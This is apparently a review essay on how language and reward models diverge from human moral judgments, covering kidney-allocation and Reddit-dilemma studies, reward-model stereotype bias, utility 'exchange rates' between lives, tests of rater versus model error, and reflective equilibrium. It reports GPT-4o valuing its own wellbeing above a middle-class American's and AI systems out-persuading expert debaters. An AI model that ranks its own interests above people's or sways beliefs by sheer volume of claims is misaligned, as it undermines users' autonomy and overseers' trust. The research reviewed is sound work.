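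Even those ratios depended on how the researchers asked the questions. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku put drinking first when they answered all the questions in one conversation, but age first when each question came in a fresh conversation.

Dickerson and colleagues used scenarios that earlier researchers had designed to divide people, so that they could separate hard cases from merely complicated ones. In the control questions, where one patient was better in every respect, more than 90% of people typically agreed, and so did the models. On the divisive questions, most models often chose a different patient than most people did. The models gave more weight to the years a patient would gain and the hours the patient could work after the transplant, while people gave more weight to time already spent waiting and to obesity.

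People also hesitate more than the models do. When Dickerson and colleagues added the option of flipping a coin, people used it across nearly all the questions, while the models rarely did. Rewording the option, for instance as "I need more information", made little difference for most models.

Some of this divergence is easy to reduce. The researchers trained four open models on 3,960 choices by 132 people and tested them on further choices by the same people. The best model, Qwen-3-14B, went from 58% correct to 77%, about as good as a simple decision tree trained on the same data. No single prediction can match people who disagree about the same pair, which may explain part of the remaining error. Training with the coin option also taught the models to flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips came where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the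 person had flipped.

### The gap grows as people divide

Many people ask chatbots about everyday conflicts, such as whether they have treated a friend badly. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected such dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and strangers judge their behaviour. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the posts and discarded any it still recognised as coming from the forum, because the models they were testing might have seen the original comments in training. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human verdicts, an average of 32 per dilemma.

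For each dilemma, the researchers asked a model for as many verdicts as people had given and compared the proportions of human and model verdicts that found the behaviour acceptable. The average gap was 0.25 for the best GPT models and 0.28 for the Claude models. A gap of 0.25 could mean that 60% of people found the behaviour acceptable and the model said so 85% of the time. Pooling the answers of several models reduced the gap to 0.22.

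The models came close to people when nearly everyone agreed. Where people were almost evenly divided, the gap rose to about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.30 for the pool. Two groups of 32 people drawn from the same evenly divided crowd would have shares that differed by about 0.10 on average through chance alone. A model that always gave the majority's verdict would have a gap of only 0.05 when people split 95 to 5, but 0.45 when they split 55 to 45. We should therefore expect the gap to rise for any model that repeats one answer, even if it always sides with the majority.

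Russo and colleagues found that the models often repeated one answer on the most divisive dilemmas, usually "acceptable". This matters more than the average gap. If half of the commenters would blame someone for a quarrel, the model will probably still tell that person they did nothing wrong, and they will not learn that opinion is divided. The divergence is only from commenters on one internet forum, who are not the public as a whole.

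The reasons also differed in range. Russo and colleagues used a language model to extract the values mentioned in each explanation and grouped them under 60 headings. Nine of the ten most common values were the same for people and models, but the top ten made up 81.6% of the models' mentions and only 35.2% of people's. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. Part of this difference may be stylistic, since chatbots explain themselves in uniform, rather abstract language, while forum comments are casual and specific. It is hard to tell with this method whether the models rely on fewer values or just use a narrower vocabulary to describe them.

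When the researchers added to the prompt a sample of the values people tend to cite on that topic, alignment with the human verdicts improved by 64.3% and the diversity of values by 13.1%. The models could evidently come much closer to the spread of human verdicts when given the considerations they had missed.

### The same verdict on different grounds

A model can match people's verdicts for reasons that few of them share. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had three people from a pool of five judge each of 500 short items from ETHICS, an existing collection of moral questions. The people and the models also had to give their reasons. For three of the five types of question, they chose these from fixed lists, with entries such as harm, truthfulness and keeping promises.

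Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 gave the same verdict as the human majority on 88.3% to 88.9% of items, but agreement on the grounds for those verdicts was much lower. When annotators could choose several principles, Machidon and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the number of principles that two annotators shared by the number of different principles they chose between them. If one person cites harm and broken trust, and another cites harm and disrespect, they share one principle out of three, for an overlap of 0.33.

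| Stated grounds | Between people | Between the three leading models | Between people and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles behind everyday wrongs (overlap) | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.350 |
| Principles behind duties and excuses (overlap) | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.235 |
| What is wrong with an excuse (agreement) | 0.632 | 0.767 | 0.537 |
| Why somebody deserves something (agreement) | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.648 |

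People had an overlap of only 0.420 with each other, so the models' overlap of 0.350 with people is less alarming than it looks beside 88% agreement on verdicts. In every row, the models are further from people than people are from each other, but the gap is fairly modest. (The last column also includes four open models, most of them weaker.) More strikingly, the leading models closely resemble one another. Mazeika and colleagues similarly found that language models' utility scores grew more alike as the models grew more capable, and they suspect overlapping training data is the cause. If so, a tester cannot detect a divergence by asking a second model for its opinion, since both may have it.

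In one item, somebody is asked whether they are supposed to pay cash at a toll booth and answers, "No because I stole this car." Everyone rejected the excuse, but two of the three people called it irrelevant, because stealing a car has no bearing on whether you owe the toll, while every model called it morally wrong. The same pattern held across questions about duties, where people chose "irrelevant" most often (37.9%) and the leading models chose "morally wrong" 57.0% of the time. In these cases, people cited keeping promises more than any other principle, and the models cited it much less often than people did.

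Even when a person and a model reach the same verdict, a difference in their grounds could lead them to disagree about a similar case. If the driver said instead that he was in a hurry, a person who thought the theft irrelevant to the toll would think the hurry irrelevant too, but a model that objected only to the theft would have no reason to reject the new excuse. A tester could ask this follow-up question, and if the model still rejected the excuse, its stated ground probably did not produce the original verdict. Machidon and colleagues treat the grounds as what a model expresses, not as evidence of how it reached its answer.

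Sometimes the verdicts differed as well. All the annotators thought somebody who had sold a customer a nice truck could reasonably expect the customer to recommend him, but the leading models did not. The annotators came from a broadly Central European background, and it's easy to imagine another group agreeing with the models.

### What reward models prefer without being asked

The comparisons so far concern finished assistants, but reward models also matter because whatever raises a reward model's score tends to become more common in the assistant trained on it. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested 27 systems that can score answers and examined five leading reward models in detail. In one experiment, a model scored two continuations of the same short text, one that followed a stereotype about a social group and one that went against it.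 A model with no preference would score the anti-stereotype continuation higher in about half of the pairs.

Skywork-8B, one of the most downloaded reward models, seems almost perfectly neutral overall. Converting its published log-odds into percentages gives this breakdown:

| Subject of the stereotype | Pairs | Anti-stereotype scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 976 | 57% |
| Profession | 827 | 42% |
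| Gender | 242 | 36% |
| Religion | 78 | 60% |
| All | 2,123 | 49% |

The overall figure is close to 50% because opposite tendencies cancel. The result for religion could be chance, since it rests on only 78 pairs. Other models share the gender result. Of the 16 dedicated reward models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested, 12 significantly preferred gender stereotypes and none significantly preferred the opposite. The experiment included no human ratings of the same pairs, so it measures distance from neutrality rather than disagreement with people. The people whose comparisons trained these models might not have been neutral either.

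A second test of gender bias, which uses pairs of sentences that differ only in a pronoun, can give a different result. The reward model ArmoRM-8B scored the female version higher in 51% of pairs, which is close to neutral, yet it had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes of the five models in the first experiment. A company that ran only the pronoun test would have concluded that the model had no gender bias to fix.

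A reward model's general quality predicts only some of its divergences from people. Models that rank higher on RewardBench, the standard benchmark for reward models, were also better at picking safe or morally acceptable answers where a labelled correct answer existed, with a rank correlation of 0.80. But their rank had no clear relation to the size of their gender bias on the pronoun test.

Some results depend heavily on the prompt. InternLM2-7B appeared to avoid stereotypes so strongly that it preferred an irrelevant sentence to a sensible but stereotyped one in 56% of pairs. Adding an instruction to continue the text reduced this to 13%. On everyday questions of right and wrong, INF-ORM-70B's accuracy rose from 39.4% to 99.6% once the prompt made clear what to judge. Ghazaryan and Dönmez rightly conclude that the low scores reflect the format rather than bad ethical judgement. The preferences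 about gender, profession and race mostly stayed in the same direction when the instruction changed, which makes them more credible.

It is harder to say where such preferences come from. Developers build a reward model from a base model, which is a language model trained on large amounts of text. The preferences might come from that base model or from the raters. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that higher-ranked systems avoided racial and religious stereotypes more, but this relation disappeared when they compared only systems built on the same family of base models. This is consistent with reward models inheriting some preferences from the base model, though families may differ in other ways too.

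Models from the same family can still differ on gender. Three of the five models studied in detail belong to the Llama 3 family, and on the pronoun test they preferred the female version in 27%, 47% and 51% of pairs. Two of them even used related training comparisons. Something in the individual training run must therefore matter too.

Separate evidence suggests that base models already contain many moral judgments before any rater is involved. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, used an algorithm that labels moral statements as true or false without seeing any human labels. It searches for labels that don't contradict each other and that the base model can easily predict from one another. On about 2,000 everyday moral judgments, the resulting labels matched people's at least 81% of the time for all four models tested. A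 developer who trains a reward model from such a base therefore starts with a model that already contains many moral judgments. But this result concerns judgments that people share, and it doesn't trace any particular bias from a base model into a reward model. Tracing one requires training reward models from different bases on identical comparisons.

### Exchange rates between lives

The most startling divergences come from Mazeika and colleagues, who used their fitted utility functions to estimate how many lives from one country a model would trade for a life from another. From the model's forced choices between two outcomes, the researchers estimated a mean utility μ and a variance σ² for each outcome, where the variance represents how inconsistently the model treats it. The probability that the model picks x over y is then

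P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y)/√(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Φ(z) is the probability that a value drawn from a standard normal distribution is below z. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model picks x 84% of the time. If each variance is 2, the model picks x only 69% of the time with the same difference in means. The Bradley–Terry model has no separate term for this kind of inconsistency.

For lives, the outcomes were quantities, such as a number of people from a given country. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve for each country X:

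U_X(N) = a_X ln(N) + b_X

Because the curves are logarithmic, going from one life to ten adds as much utility as going from ten to a hundred. An exchange rate is the pair of quantities at which two curves give the same utility. Suppose a is 1 for both Japan and the United States, and b is 2.3 higher for Japan. One Japanese life then has the same utility as ten American lives, because ln(10) is about 2.3. Mazeika and colleagues report roughly this rate for GPT-4o. They also found that the model valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

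Small errors in utility can change these rates a lot, because the calculation turns a difference in utility into a ratio of lives. In the illustration, a gap of 3.0 instead of 2.3 would give 20 American lives for one Japanese life, and a gap of 1.6 would give five. The direction of the preference is therefore much better supported than the ratio of ten to one.

It is also unclear what the rate describes. Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o may deny valuing one country's people over another's if asked outright, and they take its pattern of choices as revealing values that the direct answer hides. But a forced choice is also just a question, and we need to know how the model acts to decide which answer deserves more trust. Mazeika and colleagues began to test this with open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option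 a little over 60% of the time, which is far from random but leaves many answers that the utilities do not predict.

The experiment on lives put its questions only to models, not people. Its results diverge from the principle that all lives count equally, which most people would endorse if asked. But people forced to choose between one-line descriptions might not follow it either. The rates for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, are also not evidence about the models that have replaced it.

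### When the answer changes with the question

Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and combined the results. This removes the bias towards one position from the scores, but it also hides how large that bias was. For example, a model that picks x every time when x comes first and 40% of the time when x comes second gets a combined score of 70%, the same as a model that picks x 70% of the time in either position. A model that always picks the first option scores 50% on every question and looks indifferent.

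Dickerson and colleagues reported results separately for each order in which the patients were described. When patient B was described before patient A, Claude 3.5 Haiku's preferred patient changed in five of the 14 pairs, GPT-4o's in one, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's in none. All these changes occurred in pairs where the patients had different numbers of dependents, so Claude's apparent preference for patients with fewer dependents is less stable than it first seemed. In a pair that differed only in number of dependents, Claude chose the patient with fewer 92% of the time at the default setting, but only 30% of the time when the researchers reduced the randomness of its answers. These results seem more likely to reflect the lack of a stable preference about dependents than an unusual preference.

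Changing the wording of a statement can also change its subject. Alizadeh and colleagues tested models on 8,094 statements that combined 213 social groups with 38 human rights, and counted each failure to affirm a right as an error. After chat training, models made errors on 9.85% of present-tense statements, such as the claim that poor people have the right to own property. Errors fell sharply when the statement was that poor people *should* have this right. They suggest that the models have learned human aspirations against bias. But someone who cares deeply about the poor might also deny that they have the right everywhere today, because the first statement can be read as a description of the world, so we should expect the answers to change.

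So before treating a shift as a sign of unreliability, a tester has to ask whether the change in wording should have mattered. The order in which two patients appear should not affect who gets a kidney, so a preference that reverses with the order is poor evidence of a value. Likewise, the ten-to-one exchange rate would be much harder to dismiss if it persisted when the researchers described the same lives in several equivalent ways.

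### Rewriting the scores to match a simulated public

Mazeika and colleagues then changed the utilities they disliked, using a simulated citizen assembly as the target. A citizen assembly is a group of ordinary people selected by lot to consider a public question. The researchers drew profiles of citizens from United States census data, collected preferences for these simulated citizens, and trained a language model to match its choices to those preferences. They report that this reduced the model's political bias and that the effect carried over to scenarios outside the training data.

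The researchers had also used simulated people to help measure the bias. They compared the models' preferences over 150 policy proposals with those of more than 30 politicians and party averages, using Llama 3.3 70B to imitate the politicians. The models clustered on the left. If the imitation exaggerates the differences between politicians, it also distorts the measured distance between them and the models.

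Language models may not be able to stand in for a varied public. Russo and colleagues gave their models an age and a gender, sampled from what forum users had said about themselves, but the verdicts came no closer to the human distribution than those of an ordinary GPT model. Dickerson and colleagues showed models examples of a particular person's kidney choices and still could not recover that person's preferences. A simulated assembly may therefore contain less disagreement than a real one with the same census profiles.

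Training a model to match the simulated assembly moves it towards another model's simulation of the public. How far it still diverges from actual citizens is unknown until somebody asks them, which need not be expensive. A few hundred people whose profiles match those of the simulated members could answer a sample of the same questions, and the researchers could then compare the two groups' average answers and how widely each group disagreed.

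## When the model and people disagree, how can one tell who is mistaken?

To tell whether the model or the rater is mistaken, a tester has to know why they disagree and what would make an answer wrong. One usable definition is that an answer is wrong if it conflicts with the judgment the rater would make with fuller information, though the authority of such idealised preferences is open to dispute. By this definition raters can be wrong too, because a hurried or misinformed answer may not match their own considered view.

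### Seven causes and their checks

In the kidney example, 70 of 100 raters chose patient A, while the reward model predicted that 40% would. At least seven things could cause a gap like this.

| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| A careless label | Ask the same raters again on another day | Their answers change in no particular direction |
| A rater's false factual belief | Supply the facts and ask again | Many raters move the same way |
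| Context the model lacked | Show raters only what the model received | Their answers move towards the model's prediction |
| Pooling of groups who differ | Split the raters by group | The model fits the average but not the groups |
| A shortcut the model learned | Change only a detail that should not matter, such as the length of a patient's description | The model's score changes |
| The question's wording | Reword the question and keep the facts the same | People's answers or the model's change |
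| A real difference in values | Run all the other checks, then ask for reasons | The disagreement remains, and both sides accept the same facts |

A disagreement can have several causes at once. Suppose some raters wrongly believe that patient B's earlier drinking would ruin the new kidney. When researchers correct this, support for A falls from 70% to 62%. They then hide how long each patient has waited, which the model never received, and support falls to 45%. Of the original 30-point gap between the raters and the model, the false belief accounts for 8 points and the missing context for 17, which leaves 5 unexplained. (Running the checks in another order might divide the points differently.) Since the raters' informed view is 62%, the model was wrong by 22 points rather than 30.

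Pooling can also hide an error. Suppose that 48 of the 50 raters who have cared for somebody on dialysis choose A, but only 22 of the other 50 do. A model that predicts 70% for everyone looks perfect, yet it is 26 points off for both groups. (Pooled majorities can even run in a circle, which no single set of scores can reproduce.)

Some shortcuts come from the raters. *Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026) notes that the people who compare a model's answers are typically not experts in ethics and often struggle to judge complex arguments. Training can then reward formatting and apparent confidence. When it does, the model will agree with the raters' first choices, and the fault appears only when testers give both answers the same layout and ask people to judge them again.

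Rewording can change what is being judged, as it did with the statements about rights. *A moral Turing test* describes a well-known example in which people are less willing to sacrifice one person by pushing him off a footbridge than by diverting a trolley towards him. Language models reproduce this pattern. But pushing someone is a different act from diverting a trolley, so the contrast does not test wording alone.

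A tester can't test directly for a difference in values, so they infer one when nothing else explains the disagreement. This inference can be wrong. In *Bounded Morality*, Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026) point out that people who share the same values can reach different verdicts because nobody can consider everything. One rater might consider everyone on the waiting list, while another considers only two patients but follows the consequences for them over many years. Before calling this a conflict of values, the tester could ask both raters to consider the same people over the same period.

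### When raters have the facts wrong

Raters can have false beliefs about the system they are training as well as about the case in front of them. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training with a reward model.) A rater who thinks the car drives perfectly will prefer the cliff road. If the trained car drives less than perfectly, that preference could send it over the edge, even though the rater only wanted a quick and safe journey.

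To test whether such beliefs affect real choices, the researchers showed one group a video of a simulated car driving well and another a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. Both groups then compared pairs of clips of legal driving, one faster and one more cautious. Those who had seen the crash favoured caution more (p = 0.015, with 46 people in each group). The effect was small, the analysis used only answers that people gave with extreme confidence, and neither group differed significantly from people who saw no video. The experiment shows that beliefs can shift labels, but gives little idea of how often they do so in ordinary training.

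The cost of a false belief can be large. In a simulated grid with a cliff, an agent that never slipped earned an average of 7.92 points when the simulated rater knew this. It earned only 3.49 when the rater assumed that it moved at random a tenth of the time. Dandekar and colleagues also prove a limit for a simple setting with noiseless labels. If a rater misjudges the value of one action by δ, the trained agent loses at most

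δ/(1 − γ)

where γ is the weight on each step's reward relative to the step before. With γ at 0.9, an error of 1 point can cost up to 10.

Supplying the facts is a risky check, however, because whoever selects the facts can steer the answers. Dandekar and colleagues distinguish informing raters from manipulating them by whether the demonstrations represent how the system actually behaves. The same test applies to facts about patients. A hospital that described only the drinkers who did well after a transplant would move votes towards B, even if every description were true.

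### How often people change their own answers

Asking again is the easiest check, but a changed answer does not always correct a mistake. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) gave people 60 choices between kidney patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the choices were repeated, with the patients and their features reordered. In the larger of two studies, which analyzed 52 people, participants departed from their usual choice at most 1% of the time on three easy cases and 12% to 14% of the time on three controversial ones. Only five people gave the same answer every time to all six.

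Carelessness does not seem to explain most of these changes. People took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1 in one case. A window asked them to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. They were less consistent when their other answers implied that they gave the two patients nearly equal priority. These look like close calls, so a model that disagrees with one of these answers is not clearly wrong about the person. Even a model that always predicted a person's usual choice would disagree with about one in eight of their answers on the controversial cases.

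People also change their judgments in moral dilemmas that don't involve kidneys. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, people judged six dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, then judged them again about a week later. On average, 14% crossed the midpoint of the scale between the two sessions.

People may also change their answers because they have thought further. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) followed 404 people over three to five sessions and found that they changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time when asked again which patient should get a kidney. Participants who gave stable answers tended to rely on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. A model should follow their earlier answers if they did this because they were tired, but their later ones if practice had helped them work out what mattered. The choices fit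 both explanations, so Keswani and colleagues recommend asking people for their reasons too.

These changes also affect how accurately a model can predict people's choices. When Keswani and colleagues trained a model on each person's choices, the error rate was 16 points higher for people whose answers and apparent decision rules both shifted than for people who were steady in both. Predictions for the unsteady group also tended to get worse as time passed after training.

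### The arithmetic of a disagreement

With an error rate for each side, we can estimate who is more likely to be mistaken. Suppose that labels are wrong 10% of the time, the model is wrong 5% of the time, and the errors are independent. On a yes-or-no question, the two disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong:

- label wrong, model right: 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095
- model wrong, label right: 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045

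They disagree on 14% of questions, and the label is the mistaken one in 0.095/0.14, or 68%, of these cases.

The answer changes if the model does worse on unusual cases. If it errs 20% of the time there, the chance that only the label is wrong is 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08, and the chance that only the model is wrong is 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18, so the label is mistaken in only 31% of disagreements. A company that trusted the model in every dispute because of the 68% would be wrong in more than two thirds of disputes about unusual cases.

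Better labels also change which side is more likely to be mistaken. If a rater's errors are independent, asking the rater three times and taking the majority answer cuts the label error rate from 10% to 2.8%. If the model's error rate is still 5%, the label is now mistaken in 35% of disagreements. But a rater with a false belief will probably give the same wrong answer three times, so repetition mainly removes careless errors.

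Independence is the least realistic assumption, because the model learned from labels like these. Suppose that, out of 1,000 questions, the labels are wrong on 100, the model is wrong on 50, and both are wrong on 40. The two then disagree on 70 questions, and the label is wrong on 60 of them, or 86%. The model looks excellent on these disagreements, but 40 of its 50 errors are on questions where it agrees with the label. If the errors were independent, only about five would be. Testers therefore also need to check a sample of agreements, especially since Machidon and colleagues found that matching verdicts can rest on different grounds.

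All of these calculations require someone to first determine the correct answers to at least a sample of questions, because the 5% and the 10% are error rates measured against those answers. Under the definition based on fuller information, this means giving raters the facts and the time to reconsider.

Having experts judge the sample instead would not avoid the problem. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist's verdicts on cases such as a patient refusing treatment. It needed one definite answer for each case, so it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, as ethicists often do. Suppose one ethicist finds the label mistaken in 95 of 140 disagreements, and a colleague thinks the model was mistaken in 40 of those 95. If they agree about the rest, the label's share of the mistakes is 68% by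 the first ethicist's standard and 39% by the colleague's, for the same labels and the same model.

### A model trained in a slaveholding society

The usual test treats raters' informed judgment as correct, and it works worst when the raters share a moral mistake. A reward model trained on the opinions of slaveholders would score slavery favorably if it predicted their judgments accurately. If it scored abolition higher, the test would count this as the model's error, unless the slaveholders would change their minds when better informed.

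Some defenders of slavery might change their view if they knew the facts. They relied partly on false claims about enslaved people, and testers can correct those like any other false belief. Testers could also ask the enslaved people, whose opinions the builders left out of the data. But some slaveholders would keep their view even with all the facts, because they profited from slavery or did not care whom it harmed. Writers in 2026 disagree about whether a model's dissent from such people could count as moral progress.

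*Justice After Identity* (2026) argues that training a system to maximise raters' approval aligns it with that procedure and not necessarily with justice. This is a reason to take a model's dissent seriously, but a system that disagrees with the raters may not be aligned with justice either. The paper also warns that a model can write a polished reconciliation of views that still conflict, so eloquence would not show that the model's dissent was right.

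Moral realism offers the most direct case for progress. Sekatskaya considers whether an advanced AI could discover moral truths for itself. It would then depart from human values only where people had missed one. Sekatskaya does not think we can rely on this. Even if realism is true, people would see only that the model disagreed with them, and a faulty model would disagree with them too.

Kanwal and colleagues do not assume one true morality. They define progress as lower regret, meaning less value lost, against a fixed moral objective. They also argue that a system that imitates human judgments risks copying the limits of human reasoning. Suppose that slavery gives ten free people 1 point each and takes 10 points from each of five enslaved people, while abolition leaves everyone at 0. If the objective counts everybody, slavery scores 10 − 50 = −40. Choosing it has a regret of 40, and the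 model's disagreement with people who favor slavery is progress. If the objective counts only free people, slavery scores 10, and abolition has a regret of 10. Kanwal and colleagues say they are not arguing for any particular values. Their definition is useful where people already agree about who counts, but slaveholders and abolitionists disagreed about whether enslaved people did.

In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) holds that an AI would have an ethics of its own only if it could derive its own moral principles, intend to act on them, and revise them when it found inconsistencies. Lu thinks current language models do not meet these conditions, so their moral outputs reflect the values of the people who design and train them. Lu compares a system that did meet them with AlphaGo, the Go program whose new strategies professional players studied and adopted. If a far more competent AI disagreed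 with people about ethics, Lu thinks it would be hard to justify requiring it to follow human views, but people who deferred to it might rely on it too much.

The comparison with Go leaves out that players knew AlphaGo's strategies were good because it won its games. An abolitionist model has nothing equivalent to winning. Lu's verdict on current models is also open to question, because it rests partly on their working by predicting the next piece of text, while Lu's conditions are meant to concern what a system can do rather than how it does it.

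*Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) rejects the idea of a stable standard for measuring progress. Its example is the COVID-19 pandemic, when many people quickly came to see refusing to share health or location data as irresponsible instead of principled. On this view, morality is plural and changes over time, so any fixed choice of values treats a temporary view as universal. That is a good objection to freezing a model's values on the day its training ends. But the example may only show people applying the same values to new facts, since sharing data could prevent far more harm during a pandemic. And if no moral standard lasts, the abolition of slavery was just a change of opinion, which few people would accept.

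A model's dissent could still be useful even if it doesn't settle who is mistaken. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* reports that some scholars think such advisors should encourage people to reflect and challenge their assumptions, not act as moral arbiters. An abolitionist model could give slaveholders a reason to reconsider slavery. If it persuaded them, that might seem to show that the model was right.

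### Why winning people over is weak evidence

People can be impressed or convinced by moral advice whether or not it is right. Dillion and colleagues (2025) found that people rated a language model's moral advice above an ethicist's. Such ratings measure how good the advice seems, and writing style may account for some of the difference. The pilot study in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* tried to control for style by giving GPT-4 an example of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's writing to imitate, then compared its advice with his on 20 dilemmas from his New York Times column. This makes the comparison fairer, but participants still judged which advice was more useful. In a slaveholding society, readers might give their highest ratings to advice that left slavery alone.

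Models are also very good at changing people's minds. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rate it again. AI systems moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, four of whom were world champions. Of the people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

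The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across the conditions in the first two studies, the number of checkable claims per conversation explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

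If a mistaken model can persuade nearly as many people as a correct one, its success says little about which kind it is. Suppose that a model with the right view wins over 48% of its opponents, a model with the wrong view wins over 45%, and we are initially 30% confident that ours is right. Seeing it convince one opponent raises our confidence to

(0.30 × 0.48)/(0.30 × 0.48 + 0.70 × 0.45) ≈ 31%

Convincing thousands of people would tell us more only if we knew both success rates precisely, and nobody does.

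Much of the persuasion also wears off. Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI systems' average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A vote held straight after a discussion would therefore record many opinions that people later abandon. (The participants were online volunteers discussing policy with strangers, so convictions about something like slavery might be harder to move in the first place.)

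A fairer trial would give the opposing view an equally skilled advocate, have someone independent check the facts, and ask people for their verdict again months later. That would make it harder for a model to persuade people just by producing more arguments. But the raters' informed judgment could still be wrong, since some slaveholders could have heard both sides, accepted every fact and still voted to keep slavery.

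## Can people's own judgments after reflection serve as the standard?

Giving raters the facts corrects only some of their mistakes. A rater can know everything relevant about two kidney patients and still apply a rule to one of them that she would reject in any other case. Reflective equilibrium and idealised preferences are two stricter standards. A rater reaches reflective equilibrium when she has revised her particular judgments and her general principles until they agree. Her idealised preferences are what she would want if she knew more, were more consistent or had thought for longer. Builders could adopt either standard without first deciding whether moral truths exist, because both start from what people think or want.

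### From a vote for A to a vote for B

The philosopher John Rawls described the method of reflective equilibrium in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), and Norman Daniels developed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls it the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. It begins with considered judgments, which people make when they are reasonably well informed, calm, and have nothing to gain or lose from the answer. (Patient A's sister would not qualify.)

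Suppose Ruth is one of the 100 raters. Patient A would gain 12 years of life from the kidney and has spent six years on dialysis. Patient B would gain 20 years and has waited one year, but B's heavy drinking helped cause the illness.

1. Ruth judges that A should get the kidney, because B drank.
2. She looks for a principle behind this judgment and settles on the rule that people who helped cause their own illness should go to the back of the queue.
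3. The rule also sends a climber to the back, because his kidneys failed after a fall. Ruth thinks that would be outrageous.
4. She now has to change the rule, her view of the climber, or her view of B.

In narrow reflective equilibrium, Ruth makes the smallest change that resolves the conflict. She adds an exception for accidents to her rule and still votes for A. This makes her initial opinions consistent, but neither Rawls nor Daniels thought that was enough. For wide reflective equilibrium, she must also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and theories from other fields. She reads about addiction and comes to doubt that B chose to drink as freely as the climber chose to climb. Since she already refuses to penalise the climber, she can no longer justify penalising B. She drops the rule and the judgment that led to it. She then weighs only the years gained and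 the time waited, and decides, with some regret, that B should have the kidney.

Daniels added that background theories need support of their own. Ruth's belief that addicts drink freely would add support to her vote if it rested on evidence from addiction research, but not if she had adopted it only because she wanted A to win.

To hold a model to this standard, testers compare its scores with the judgments raters reach after reflection. The model scored B higher, so Ruth's first vote counted against it, but her final vote agrees with it. In the earlier example, support for A fell to 62% once raters had the right facts about B's drinking. If it falls to 50% after they have also worked through their principles, the model's forecast of 40% is off by 10 points instead of 22. A tester should also check how the model ranks the climber, because a model could match Ruth's verdict by scoring B higher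 and still violate her principles by sending the climber to the back of the queue.

Nobody finishes this process. Rawls wanted people to consider every principle to which their judgments might plausibly conform, but he doubted that anyone could. An earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes the best equilibrium as the one that a person feels no inclination to revise further. A tester could therefore stop once Ruth has changed nothing in two sessions, but the theory has no rule for how many sessions are enough.

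Rawls also let people discard judgments in which they have little confidence. In kidney allocation, Boerstler and colleagues found that people's answers are least steady in the controversial cases. Discarding low-confidence judgments would therefore give a cleaner standard, but it would remove much of what a tester needs to assess decisions about the patients over whom people and models disagree most. The philosopher Joseph Raz objected that people will probably drop such judgments during reflection, but that low confidence is no reason to exclude them beforehand. He seems right, at least for this use.

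Some researchers want to use computers in this process. Beisbart, Betz and Brun, in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, built a formal model in which an agent has a set of commitments and a theory meant to systematise them. *Justice After Identity* suggests that language models could help by comparing principles, finding counterexamples and pointing out inconsistent judgments. In Ruth's case, a chatbot could have supplied the example of the climber. Yi, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Unpacking the Ethical Value Alignment in Big Models*, propose training a model on general principles and on patterns in people's moral judgments at the same time, so that each constrains the other. They have not tested the idea, and they treat the principles as high-priority foundations, which fits awkwardly with a method that lets people give up any principle.

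### Can reflection go wrong?

A person can reason carefully from terrible judgments, such as a slaveholder's, to a conclusion that is coherent but still terrible. Richard Brandt complained that nobody had shown why people's starting beliefs deserve any credence. Defenders reply that wide reflection exposes those beliefs to every relevant argument, so few of the worst should survive. If some do, that need not discredit the method, just as a scientist's unshakeable belief in creationism does not discredit science.

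T. M. Scanlon argues that we can accept that somebody has searched conscientiously for reflective equilibrium without accepting that their principles are justified. We can therefore use the method without having to accept that a slaveholder's principles are justified if he reaches equilibrium. But this also makes equilibrium a weaker standard for a value model, because a model could match a conscientious person's equilibrium perfectly and still be unjustified.

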